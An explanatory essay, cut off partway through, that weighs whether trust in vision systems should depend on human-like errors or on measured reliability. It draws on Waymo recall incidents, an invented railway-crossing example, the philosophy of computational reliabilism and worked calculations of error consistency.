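# Whether trusting a vision system requires human-like errors or only measured reliability

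## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A vision system is software that turns images into labels, detections or decisions. Hospitals use vision systems to read scans, and robotaxi companies use them to drive. Some now do better than people on average but still make mistakes that hardly any person would make. The robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, are a well-documented case, although they also rely on planning software and other sensors. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death over that distance, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected from average human drivers in the same cities. The expected number comes from a human benchmark, which is the crash rate of people doing the same task under comparable conditions. Waymo produces these figures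 itself, but it bases them on crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and outsiders can download the list and redo the comparison.

On 8 May 2026, one of these cars came to an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled it to stop, and it stopped at the line. Passing traffic then hid the officer for a moment. With nothing apparently in its way, the car moved off and hit a vehicle that was emerging from behind a large obstruction. This account is from Waymo's recall filing, as reported in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. A Reuters report, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, confirms that the car followed the officer's directions before something hid the officer. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* points out that drivers know a stop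 signal still holds while a truck passes in front of the person who gave it. A distracted person might creep forward too, but not because the officer had dropped out of sight. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recall, in practice a software update, covered all 4,488 of Waymo's cars.

An assessor must decide whether a system with such a record may operate where its mistakes can injure people, and can approve it, refuse it, or approve it within limits. California imposed limits in November 2026, when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways but not from its other roads. The cars had driven into closed freeway lanes eleven times between 1 October and 9 November, without a collision or an injury. According to Rivers, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety"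 because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were at work. The department's stated reasons were that the errors recurred and exposed people to danger, not that they were strange. Other observers do object to the strangeness. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, writes that no other driver would have tried, as one Waymo car did, to pass police who were deliberately slowing every lane of a freeway. The dispute is over whether that objection should count separately once the assessor knows how often the system fails and how much harm follows.

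### From labelled images to answers

The simplest output of a vision system is a label for a whole image, such as "cat". A detector also gives the object's position, usually as a box around it, and further software turns labels and positions into a decision such as braking. An error in a label or position may or may not change that decision. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car that was pulling over in an alley struck a wooden utility pole at 8 mph, according to The Robot Report. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, traces such collisions to a "low damage score" that the perception software assigned to the pole. For a collision to occur, the map also had to lack a hard edge between the pole and the driving surface, and the pole had to stand in the car's intended path.

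Most current vision systems are deep neural networks. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) describes these as very large collections of simple units joined by connections of variable strength, called weights. Training uses images that people have already labelled. For each image, the network outputs a number for every possible label. A training program compares these numbers with the human label and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the output closer to that label. After many such corrections, engineers fix the weights and test the network on images not used in training. AlexNet, whose victory in a 2012 competition made the method dominant, was trained on 1.2 million images and then sorted 50,000 new ones into 1,000 classes.

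The network learns to use whatever features separated the labels in its training images. Nobody specifies these features, and people may or may not use the same ones.

### What an assessor can measure

An error rate is the share of cases in which the system's answer is wrong, and it means little without a definition of "wrong". AlexNet's error rate was 16.4%, or 8,200 of the 50,000 test images. The competition's scorers accepted an answer if the true label was among the network's five highest-ranked labels, so a stricter rule would have given a higher rate. Crash statistics similarly depend on which crashes are counted. Compared with the human benchmark, Waymo has 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 82% fewer with any reported injury.

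The tested range is the set of conditions under which someone has measured performance. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so the 95% figure does not cover closed freeway lanes. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. Vehicle regulators use a related term, "operational design domain", for the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to operate. California approved a larger domain for Waymo in November 2025 (Waymo, *Advice Letter 0004*). The domain and the tested range can differ, since Waymo's cars were driving on freeways while its published comparison covered only surface streets. An operator can also shrink the domain after a failure. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service as an interim measure after it emerged that the cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on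 faster roads.

It is hard to say exactly where a tested range ends. *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on a safety blog, supposes that the car would have handled the alley without trouble in normal driving, and that it failed because it was pulling over at a spot where the map showed safe ground but there was a pole. The tested range may have included alleys but not pulling over at such a spot. The post also raises the question of how the low damage score got through peer review, simulation and road testing.

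Distribution shift is a difference between the images a vision system encounters in use and those used to train or test it. Wichmann and Geirhos describe an experiment in which people and three networks sorted pictures into 16 categories while the researchers added visual noise. At a noise level where people still got 50–60% right, the networks got about 6%, the rate expected from guessing. Networks trained on one distortion outperformed people on it but improved little or not at all on the others. By 2021, networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human robustness overall, though none came close on images that had lost their fine detail.

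Shifts also occur naturally on roads. In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix touched a pickup truck that was being towed backwards and at an angle, partly across its lane. Several minutes later a second Waymo car touched the same truck, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (2024) reports. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, identifies the hazard as a wrong prediction of the other vehicle's motion. Trucks towed this way were presumably rare in the training data, and both cars, which ran the same software, failed in the same way.

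A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that a system attaches to its answer. A detector might label one shape "person, 0.92" and another "person, 0.35", and the operator might send every answer scored below 0.5 to a member of staff. Passing a case to a person or a safe fallback in this way is a handover. Handovers are only as reliable as the scores behind them, so the assessor needs to check calibration, which is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. In a well-calibrated system, 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are right.

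Monitoring means collecting and checking a system's results once it is in use. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo filed a recall in December 2025 because its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus, then moved off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The company updated the software, but cars kept passing stopped buses, and most of the violations came after the date on which Waymo said the remedy was in place. Without monitoring after the update, the problem would have seemed fixed. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 vehicles, The Straits Times reports.

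### Three meanings of "alien"

People who call a system's errors alien may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

They may mean that the system fails on different images than people do. Wichmann and Geirhos report a study of eight networks that typically got 70–80% of standard photographs right. When the researchers turned the objects to unusual angles, accuracy fell below 20% for most of the networks and below 50% for the best. People recognise the published examples at a glance. The researchers had searched for the angles that hurt the networks most, so the results show how far accuracy can fall but not how often a camera would meet such views. NHTSA's investigators made a similar complaint about Waymo's early collisions, writing that several involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". Error consistency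 measures this kind of difference by calculating how far two observers err on the same images, after removing the agreement expected from their accuracies alone.

Or they may mean that the wrong answer itself is bizarre. A person and a machine can both fail on the same blurred photograph of a dog, the person answering "wolf" and the machine "teapot". Wichmann and Geirhos show a photograph of bananas that a standard network labels an African crocodile after a change of at most 1% to each pixel, too little for a person to mistake the fruit for anything else. Somebody has to compute such a change on purpose, so the example is more relevant to sabotage than to ordinary use. They conjecture that no equally small change could make a person see a crocodile, but concede that strictly speaking nobody knows.

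The remaining meaning concerns cues. A system may give the right answer while relying on features that people do not notice or do not use. To test which features networks use, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People who saw each picture for a fifth of a second almost always answered by shape. Networks trained on the standard set of photographs answered by texture in 57% to 83% of cases, depending on their design. Another group built a network that could use only small patches of an image and could not encode overall shape, and it performed about as well as several ordinary networks. Newer networks rely more on shape than these did, and Wichmann and Geirhos call any judgment of how closely networks resemble people a snapshot in time.

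An error is human-like if people make it on the same images and give the same wrong answer. It is alien if people would not make it on those images, however rare it is. An unusual cue can cause alien errors when the cue and the object don't occur together, as in the elephant-skinned cat, but the cue itself is not an error. The Waymo car at the police-controlled intersection failed where people succeed, but its wrong answer, "go", was ordinary.

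### The two standards and an invented railway crossing

Under the human-likeness standard, an assessor should trust a system only if its errors resemble human errors. This standard reflects the worry that people cannot anticipate or catch mistakes they would never make themselves. Under the reliability standard, measured performance, with working warnings and monitoring, is enough for trust. This standard reflects the thought that a victim is no better off because the mistake was a familiar kind. Schneier and Sanders (2025) draw much the same division in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* when they ask what engineers should do about weird errors. Their essay, which is mostly about language models, describes two lines of research, one on building models whose mistakes are more human-like and the other on building new ways to catch the mistakes that models actually make.

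An example with invented figures can quantify the disagreement. A camera checks a railway crossing for obstructions 100,000 times a year, and in 100 of those checks something is on the track. Each check has one of four outcomes.

| | Something on the track (100 checks) | Track clear (99,900 checks) |
|---|---|---|
| System reports an obstacle | Correct warning | False alarm: a train is late |
| System reports "clear" | Miss: a train may hit something | Correct all-clear |

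A miss is dangerous, while a false alarm only delays a train. The overall error rate does not distinguish between them. A system that always reported "clear" would miss all 100 obstacles in 100,000 checks, an error rate of 0.1%. A system that caught all 100 obstacles but raised 100 false alarms would have the same error rate and would endanger nobody. The assessor therefore needs both the miss rate, which is the share of the 100 obstacles that the system fails to report, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of the 99,900 clear checks in which it reports an obstacle. Because obstacles are so rare, equal percentages represent very different counts. A 1% miss rate means one missed obstacle a year, while a 1% false-alarm rate means 999 delays.

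Suppose a member of staff watching the same pictures would miss two obstacles a year, both in thick fog, and the system would miss only one, a lorry on the track in daylight. If those figures are sound, the system is the better choice by the reliability standard. By the human-likeness standard, missing the lorry counts against the system, and supporters of that standard would add that a system that can miss a lorry in daylight might also miss other things nobody has thought to test.

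## The arguments for each standard

An assessor might count the daylight lorry error against the railway-crossing system for any of three reasons. An absurd error may be worse in itself than a familiar error that does the same harm. It may be evidence that the system will fail in cases nobody has tested. Or it may make the system harder for people to work with, because they cannot foresee its mistakes. These reasons are easy to confuse, and answering one does not answer the other two.

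### Whether an absurd error is worse in itself

Suppose a train hits the lorry and kills its driver. That death is no worse than a death in fog, and the member of staff who would have seen the lorry would have missed two obstacles in fog instead. Anyone who thinks absurd errors are worse in themselves has to say how many extra collisions in fog they would accept to avoid one in daylight. Any such exchange is hard to defend to the people who use the crossing, because none of them knows beforehand which collision they would be in.

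The argument for requiring human-like errors is stronger when it concerns how people respond after an error. If somebody misses an obstacle in thick fog, others can accept the excuse that anyone might have missed it, because they can imagine themselves in the same position. Nobody can offer that excuse when a vision system misses a lorry in daylight, and the system cannot explain its mistake. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that a human expert who treats two identical cases differently can at least answer questions about why.

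But someone may still be responsible for a mistake that is hard to excuse. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, discuss the fear that doctors cannot be responsible for the results of software they do not understand. They reply that doctors already operate MRI scanners whose workings they cannot fully explain, and are still responsible for mistakes made with them. At the crossing, responsibility would shift from the moment of the miss to the decision to install the system, including whether the railway had tested it on lorries in daylight and knew of earlier misses. The lack of an excuse is a good reason to settle who is liable before approving the system, but not a good reason to prefer the arrangement with more collisions.

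### What a driving test takes for granted

A driving examiner can license a learner to drive for the rest of her life after watching her for less than an hour. She probably does not meet a loose horse, a child dressed as a ghost or a lorry lying on its side during the test. The examiner doesn't need to arrange these, because he can assume that she has ordinary human sight and has used it since infancy, and ordinary sight handles thousands of situations that nobody has listed. The test checks what varies among learners, such as how they use their mirrors.

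No such assumption covers a vision system. It may have reached a high score with cues that people do not use, and an alien error is direct proof that, in at least one place, it does not see what people see. Some invented numbers show how much a single error can matter. Suppose an assessor starts out 80% confident that a system handles untested objects roughly as people do. If it does, a year's trial has a 1% chance of turning up an alien error, and if it does not, the chance is 20%. The trial turns one up. Bayes' rule weights each possibility by how strongly it predicted what happened:

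0.8 × 0.01 ÷ (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.008 ÷ 0.048 ≈ 0.17

Her confidence drops from 80% to 17%, although one more mistake has hardly changed the error rate.

A defender of the reliability standard can accept this arithmetic but object that nobody had evidence to justify starting at 80%. An assessor who starts at 5% ends at about 0.3%, and she doesn't change her plans, because she already intended to test the system on horses, ghosts and overturned lorries. For her, the alien error only confirms that she cannot use the examiner's shortcut, and does not show that the system fails often.

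Schneier and Sanders observe that incomprehensible mistakes in people often indicate a more serious problem, and that people who make them tend not to get jobs that involve making decisions. The inference works for people because a healthy, sober person almost never drives into a plainly visible lorry, so illness or drink is a more likely explanation. It does not carry over directly to a machine that has made strange mistakes at a low, steady rate from the beginning, because one more such mistake is not a sign of a new fault.

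The main difficulty for the reliability standard is that the list of things to test is endless. Ordinary sight can handle conditions that nobody thought to include in a test. This seems to be the best argument for the human-likeness standard. But it also assumes that a system whose errors resemble people's on the tested images will continue to resemble people elsewhere, which needs to be tested by experiment.

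### Safeguards made for human mistakes

Schneier and Sanders make the practical argument at length. Casinos rotate their dealers because dealers make mistakes after too long on one task. Hospital staff write on the limb before an operation and count the instruments after it. People developed these safeguards over a long time to guard against mistakes they knew they made. Human mistakes tend to cluster and to occur at the edge of what someone knows. They increase with tiredness, and the person making them will often admit to not knowing. According to Schneier and Sanders, the mistakes of current AI models, especially language models, do not follow this pattern. They occur at seemingly random points, and the model is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

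Like human errors, the failures of vision systems cluster, but in conditions that people would not have predicted. Two Waymo cars, for example, made contact with the same badly towed pickup within minutes. A railway can add staff when fog is forecast, but it would not have thought to do so for trucks facing backwards at an angle. Cyclists who know that drivers see poorly at dusk can wear reflective jackets, but they can't take a similar precaution against a failure that nobody expects. A vision system's confidence scores could show when it is uncertain, if they are well calibrated.

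Schneier and Sanders suggest penalising a model more heavily in training for mistakes that people find unintelligible. They also suggest asking it the same question many times in slightly different ways and combining the answers, a safeguard that only works on machines because people would not tolerate the repetition. At the crossing, this would mean analysing each picture several times, slightly shifted or cropped, and holding the train if the answers disagree.

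Staff who work with a system need to know when it will fail, and human-like errors are only one way of giving them that knowledge. An electrician who cannot tell red wires from green makes errors that his colleagues would never make, but they know this, so somebody else checks the colours. Hatherley describes how the users of a machine-learning system similarly build a mental model of when to rely on it through repeated use. The practical argument therefore supports asking that failures be stable and documented. Human-like errors are still easier to predict because people need no training to do so, which matters a good deal for passers-by, who will not be trained.

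### Trusting results without knowing the mechanism

The philosophical case for the reliability standard began with computer simulations. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, start from the fact that a simulation takes more steps than anyone could follow. They call a process "epistemically opaque" to a person who cannot access and check every step that justifies its result. If justified belief required such checking, nobody would be justified in believing what a large simulation shows about the climate or an epidemic.

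Computational reliabilism adapts an idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In the computational version, a person is justified in believing a claim about a simulation's results if the belief comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. Goldman illustrates the idea with an espresso machine. A good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely only if the machine is reliable, and the owner can rely on it without understanding how the pump works.

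Durán and Formanek's argument can be extended to errors unlike human ones, which they were not writing about. If trust does not require knowing how a process works, it can hardly require that the process work the way human sight does.

It does require grounds for calling the process reliable, and Durán and Formanek name four sources of them:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly carries out the mathematics it is supposed to carry out, and validation compares its results with the world. For a vision system, the main form of validation is a test on labelled images from the intended conditions of use.
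- Robustness analysis, which looks for results that differently built models share. Their example is a pair of epidemic simulations, one following individual Italians and the other following populations on a grid. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, while the share of people affected came out 5% to 10% larger in the grid model.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, since engineers build with techniques whose past results they know. Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a good history in one field may be unreliable in another.
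- Expert knowledge, which sets the assumptions and the range within which a result is believable. They consider it rather weak by itself.

These sources have to be reliable too. For example, people usually label the test images, and a miss rate is no more reliable than those labels. Durán and Formanek accept that this starts a chain of justification and admit they cannot say where it ends. None of the sources requires errors to look human. An error unlike a human's could still matter under two of them, since it could count as another failure in validation, or an expert could take it as a sign that the test images left something out.

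Durán and Jongsma apply the theory to medicine, where many people want software that explains itself. They object that the explanation usually comes from a second program that is just as hard to inspect, so demanding transparency only moves the problem to that program. They still count transparency as one useful indicator among others. Critics took the theory for a fixed recipe, and Durán and Jongsma replied in *Response to our reviewers* (2021) that the list of indicators is open and could include estimates of a system's uncertainty. This brings the theory close to the reliability standard.

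Durán and Jongsma also argue that reliability justifies believing a result but does not, without further deliberation, justify acting on it. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. For the sake of safety, one doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's reasoning compelling, but include this gap between belief and action among their reasons for remaining afraid. Durán and Jongsma want a doctor to deliberate over each result. There is no time for that in a robotaxi, so somebody has to decide beforehand what the car should do when its vision system gives, say, a 90% probability that the road is clear.

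Medicine also supplies the best precedent for trusting results before anyone understands the mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they knew how it worked, and how lithium steadies a patient's mood is still uncertain. Treatments based on plausible theories of mechanism, on the other hand, have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning, until a series of trials showed they were wrong. High doses of beta-carotene seemed a sensible precaution for people at high risk of lung cancer, but researchers stopped a large trial early because participants who took it with a form of vitamin A had more cancer and more deaths than those who did not. The human-likeness standard also rests on a theory of mechanism, that a system that sees as people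 do will keep doing so in new situations. The theory is plausible and may be right, but it still needs to be tested.

The precedent is conditional, because regulators approve a drug for particular uses, and a good result in one disease is weak evidence about another. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026), which uses medicine as a model for the reliability of machine learning, therefore treats the boundaries of reliability separately from performance. Those boundaries are hard to draw for a vision system.

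### Reliable over which cases?

Every accuracy figure is an average over some collection of cases, and the same system can look good or bad depending on the collection. This is the reference-class problem, and it arises for the reliabilist position. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) states that the chance of forming a true belief from a model's output equals the model's accuracy "over the relevant set of situations", but somebody has to decide which set is relevant.

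That decision matters at the crossing. Suppose that 10 of the year's 100 obstacles there appear in thick fog and 4 are lorries in daylight.

| | Obstacles | Missed by staff | Missed by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick fog | 10 | 2 (20%) | 0 |
| Lorries in daylight | 4 | 0 | 1 (25%) |
| Everything else | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 2 (2%) | 1 (1%) |

Over the whole year the system is twice as good as the staff, but it is much worse for lorries in daylight. It missed one of four, which is too small a sample to give a reliable rate. If that rate did hold, and the railway installed the same system at a second crossing, beside a quarry where 40 lorries a year get stuck in daylight and there is no fog, the system would miss about 10 of them and the staff none. The railway could still truthfully cite, at both crossings, the 1% miss rate from the system's full year of use at the first.

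Hospitals face the same difficulty. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a hospital in Copenhagen. Hatherley adds that comparing doctors with a system may give different results for the whole population, the local community and patients with a particular disease, and that there may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these groups. He concludes that doctors cannot yet use computational reliabilism to decide whether to trust a system over their own judgement when the two conflict.

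One reply is to define reliability relative to a particular use. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) calls a process reliable when it usually gives adequate results across the kinds of cases in which people use it for a given task. By that definition, the system at the quarry needs its own assessment. The paper also calls the resulting reasons for trust defeasible, meaning that new evidence can overturn them. An alien error that reveals an untested kind of case is such evidence. *Beyond transparency* (2025) treats reliability as depending on what an algorithm would do in most cases, not only on its track record, which helps explain why a clean record at one crossing proves little about another. The assessor must still decide which range of cases is appropriate.

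Doboszewski and Elder (2026) give a more practical reply in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*. They defend using opaque methods to reconstruct pictures of black holes from sparse, noisy radio signals, under certain conditions. The training data must cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and researchers must keep track of biases that their design choices introduce. Researchers should also test the method first in a domain already explored by other means. Doboszewski and Elder illustrate the danger with a network trained on one family of simulated universes. It could estimate how much matter a universe contained, to within 10%, from a single galaxy. It failed on galaxies from another family of simulations, and because the network was opaque, nobody could easily find out why.

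The railway could meet the last of these conditions by running the system at the quarry while staff still watch every picture. That would reveal the trouble with lorries without requiring the system's errors to look human. But it would not settle every question about classes, because "lorries in daylight" only became a class worth counting after the system had missed one. We already know that fog, darkness, distance and fatigue matter for human observers, but nobody knows at the start how to divide the cases for a system with alien errors. The reference-class problem therefore leads back to the driving test, where the examiner relied on ordinary sight to decide which cases he could leave out.

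*Machine Learning and Knowledge* makes the related point that a reliable model can be right about a particular case without providing knowledge, somewhat as a stopped clock can happen to show the right time. Philosophers who accept a "safety condition" say that a person knows something only if the belief could not easily have been false. On this view, if a system correctly reports a clear track but would have reported the same with a lorry standing there and the sun slightly lower, the signaller does not know that the track is clear.

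### Useful patterns and artefacts

High accuracy can also rest on patterns that people cannot see, and an assessor needs to know whether to trust those patterns. In one experiment, researchers altered photographs imperceptibly so that a network mislabelled them. They then trained a second network only on the altered photographs with those wrong labels, yet it labelled ordinary photographs correctly. The invisible patterns evidently carried real information about what the photographs showed. Critics replied that what the first network had learned had leaked into the second through the labels. The experimenters agreed, but answered that only the invisible patterns could have carried it.

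They also trained networks on pictures from which they had removed such patterns. Those networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. A rule that allowed only features people can see would therefore make vision systems less accurate, and in a hospital or on a road the additional errors might injure people.

But a predictive pattern can still mislead. An artefact is a regular pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world. The pitch of a train's horn drops as the train passes, and a listener who doesn't know about the Doppler effect may conclude that the horn itself has changed. Weather forecasters who understand the effect use it to measure how fast a storm is approaching. Discarding every artefact would therefore be wasteful, but relying on one without knowing where it comes from is dangerous.

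Suppose the crossing's camera produces faint bands near large metal surfaces, and the network has learned to find lorries by them. The network passes every test with that camera, but when the railway buys a better one, the bands disappear and the network stops finding lorries. No test with the old camera could have distinguished the bands from a real feature of lorries, because both predict lorries equally well in its pictures.

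A pattern that persists across several cameras, several sites and different light is unlikely to be an artefact of any one camera. It might still be an artefact of the network's own processing, which stays the same in all these tests. Comparing networks of different designs, as in robustness analysis, would help if their artefacts were unrelated, but pictures altered to fool one network often fool others with different designs and training data. Human sight has an advantage here because people have long experience of their own illusions and know roughly when to discount them, while nobody yet has comparable knowledge of networks' artefacts.

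### When the software changes

Unlike a tablet of aspirin, which contains the same substance from year to year, a vision system may change within a month because its makers retrain it to keep up with distribution shift. Hatherley argues that this creates a problem, "update opacity", which showing reliability does not solve. For example, a doctor might enter a patient's details and get one diagnosis, then get a different one after an update for a second patient whose details match in every relevant respect. The doctor cannot tell whether the system has improved or deteriorated on such cases.

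An update that changes which errors a vision system makes can do damage even when it improves accuracy on average. Suppose the old version was right on 950 of 1,000 test images and the new one is right on 970, so the error rate has fallen from 5% to 3%. The new version corrects 39 of the old errors but gets 19 images wrong that the old version got right. Those 19 of its 30 errors are in cases where users had learned to trust the system. Engineers measure this with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that remain correct, which here is 931 ÷ 950, or 98%. Hatherley cites research in which the joint performance of people and software dropped sharply after updates and recovered only as users relearned when to rely on the software.

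Hatherley gives three reasons why the complaint does not apply a double standard, even though human experts also change their minds, often without telling anyone. Experts can explain the change, small additions to what they know rarely alter their judgment drastically, and one expert affects far fewer decisions than a system used at many sites. Developers could aim for high compatibility scores, but this tends to limit how much an update improves accuracy. He concludes that systems simple enough for people to understand may often be the best choice when the stakes are high, and disputes the common belief that they must be less accurate.

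Much of the objection is compatible with the reliability standard. A finding of reliability applies only to the version of the software that was tested, so an assessor should require new tests after each update. If people work with the software, the assessor should test them together. The objection also gives little support to requiring human-like errors. Users could learn where a system fails if its errors were consistent, even if a person would not make them, and an update that changed where human-like errors occurred would still confuse users.

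### A person and a machine checking together

The strongest argument against requiring human-like errors is that a machine working alongside a person adds safety only when it catches what the person misses. Suppose a person and a machine both watch the crossing, the train stops if either reports an obstacle, and each misses 5% of obstacles. A train is in danger only if both miss the same obstacle. If their errors are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of obstacles, or 25 in 10,000. If the machine misses exactly the obstacles that the person misses, both miss 5%, or 500 in 10,000, which is no better than the person alone.

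Most real pairs would fall somewhere between. If both observers have the same miss rate *p*, the rate of joint misses is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*), where *r* is the correlation between their misses, 0 when they are independent and 1 when they are identical. With a miss rate of 5%, a correlation of 0.2 gives 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.0475 = 0.012, or 1.2%, nearly five times the figure for independent errors. If the machine missed only things the person would catch, the correlation would be negative and there would be no joint misses.

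Several things can weaken this result. Fog makes the picture worse for both observers, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent. The person also has to judge each picture without relying on the machine, and Hatherley notes that users of such systems are prone to automation bias, which means letting the machine's answer replace their own attention. Two observers also raise more false alarms. If each has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and their false alarms are independent, delays rise from 999 a year to about 1,988. A robotaxi with nobody inside has no second observer who could intervene in the second or two available.

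This seems to contradict Schneier and Sanders, who argue that existing safeguards fail to catch strange errors. Both views can be right, because safeguards work in different ways. Rotating dealers helps because the casino knows when dealers become careless, but that knowledge is useless against a machine whose lapses follow another pattern. Double-entry bookkeeping, also on Schneier and Sanders's list, records every transaction twice, so nobody has to predict where the mistake will be. It works best when the two records do not share errors. If the crossing's staff check only the pictures that the system marks as doubtful, they will not see a lorry that it confidently overlooks. If they check every picture, that lorry is the easiest miss for them to catch.

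## Measuring how human-like the errors are, and what that predicts

How much a human checker adds to a vision system depends on how often the two fail on the same images. Researchers can measure this overlap by giving people and a system the same images and comparing their answers image by image. The human-likeness standard also assumes that a system that fails like a person on those images will cope like a person with unfamiliar ones, which the overlap alone does not establish.

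### Calculating error consistency

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency to compare people with vision systems. A person and a system classify the same images, and the researchers mark each answer only as right or wrong. They then count the images on which both were right or both were wrong. That count means little by itself, because two observers who are each right 90% of the time will match in this way on most images even if their errors are unrelated.

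Suppose a person and a system each classify 1,000 photographs:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 850 | 50 |
| Person wrong | 50 | 50 |

Each is right on 900, an accuracy of 0.90. They agree on 850 + 50 = 900 photographs, so the observed agreement is also 0.90. If their errors were independent, both would be right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes the expected agreement 0.82. Error consistency is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the two observers fill. The formula is Cohen's kappa (κ), which social scientists use to compare raters:

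κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A κ of 1 means the two observers always succeed and fail together, and a κ of 0 means they agree no more often than independent observers would. A negative κ means each tends to succeed where the other fails.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, explain κ with a model in which the system copies the person's result on a random share of the images and is right or wrong independently on the rest. If the system and the person are equally accurate, κ equals the share copied. In the example, the system would copy about 44 of the person's 100 failures and fail by chance on about 6 of the other 56, which gives the 50 shared errors in the table.

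When two observers are equally accurate, κ is also the correlation *r* in the earlier formula for joint misses at the crossing, so the higher κ is, the fewer of the first observer's misses the second will catch.

### Easy images, small samples and unequal accuracies

At the railway crossing, the staff missed two of the year's 100 obstacles and the system missed a different one, so κ is −0.01. If the system had instead missed one of the two obstacles in fog that the staff missed, κ would be 0.66. With only three errors to compare, a change in one image is enough to make the system's errors look very human-like instead of unrelated to people's. κ is misleading on easy images because both observers get nearly all of them right, and the score depends on the few that remain.

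Adding images reduces the uncertainty in κ, but slowly. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of observers whose true κ was 0.5 and found that, with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide. (A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments.) They recommend using at least 1,000 images per observer, hard enough that accuracy is ideally about 75% and at most 90%. For experiments already done, they estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means randomly drawing a new set of images from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculating κ. The spread of the results over thousands of draws shows how much κ depends on the particular images used.

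A difference in accuracy also limits the score. Suppose engineers improve the system in the table until it makes only 20 errors, all on photographs that the person also gets wrong. κ falls from 0.44 to 0.31, and the system could raise it only by making more of the person's errors. If the system made no errors, κ would be 0 whatever the person's accuracy. A low score can therefore mean that a system is better than people, so an assessor needs both accuracies to interpret κ. Klein and colleagues suggest using images that people get right half the time, because κ then equals the share of copied results whatever the system's accuracy.

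### Comparing the wrong answers

Error consistency ignores what the wrong answers were. It would count the blurred dog as an agreement, even though the person called it a "wolf" and the machine called it a "teapot". *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two systems with nearly the same accuracy, one of which mistakes bears for cats while the other mistakes them for books. The paper proposes a second measure, misclassification agreement, based on how often two observers choose the same wrong label for the images they both got wrong.

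Misclassification agreement is also calculated as Cohen's kappa. In the table above, both observers were wrong on 50 photographs. Suppose they gave the same wrong label on 30 of these, an observed agreement of 0.6, and that, given how often each observer used each label, they would have matched 10% of the time by chance. Misclassification agreement is then (0.6 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.56. If they had given the same wrong label on only 5 of the 50, the rate expected by chance, it would be 0. Error consistency would be 0.44 in both cases.

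Xu and colleagues compare this to marking a multiple-choice exam. Two students who keep choosing the same wrong options may share a misunderstanding, but the questions may also have been ambiguous. Similarly, a person and a system may both call a blurred dog a wolf because the blur makes it look like one, not because they process images alike. The measure also needs a large experiment, since 1,000 photographs left only 50 to compare.

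Error consistency measures one meaning of "alien", failing on different images than people do, and misclassification agreement measures another, giving bizarre answers. Neither can detect the third, using unusual cues to reach right answers, because both are calculated only from errors or from whether an answer was right.

### What the comparisons have found

In a 2020 paper, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen standard networks and with CORnet-S, a network built to imitate the primate visual system. All of these networks are now old. The people saw each picture briefly and chose among 16 categories. On a set of 1,280 shape-and-texture pictures like the elephant-skinned cat, κ averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network. CORnet-S had the leading score on a benchmark of similarity to the primate brain, but its κ with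 people was 0.066. AlexNet, from 2012, had a κ of 0.080 with people.

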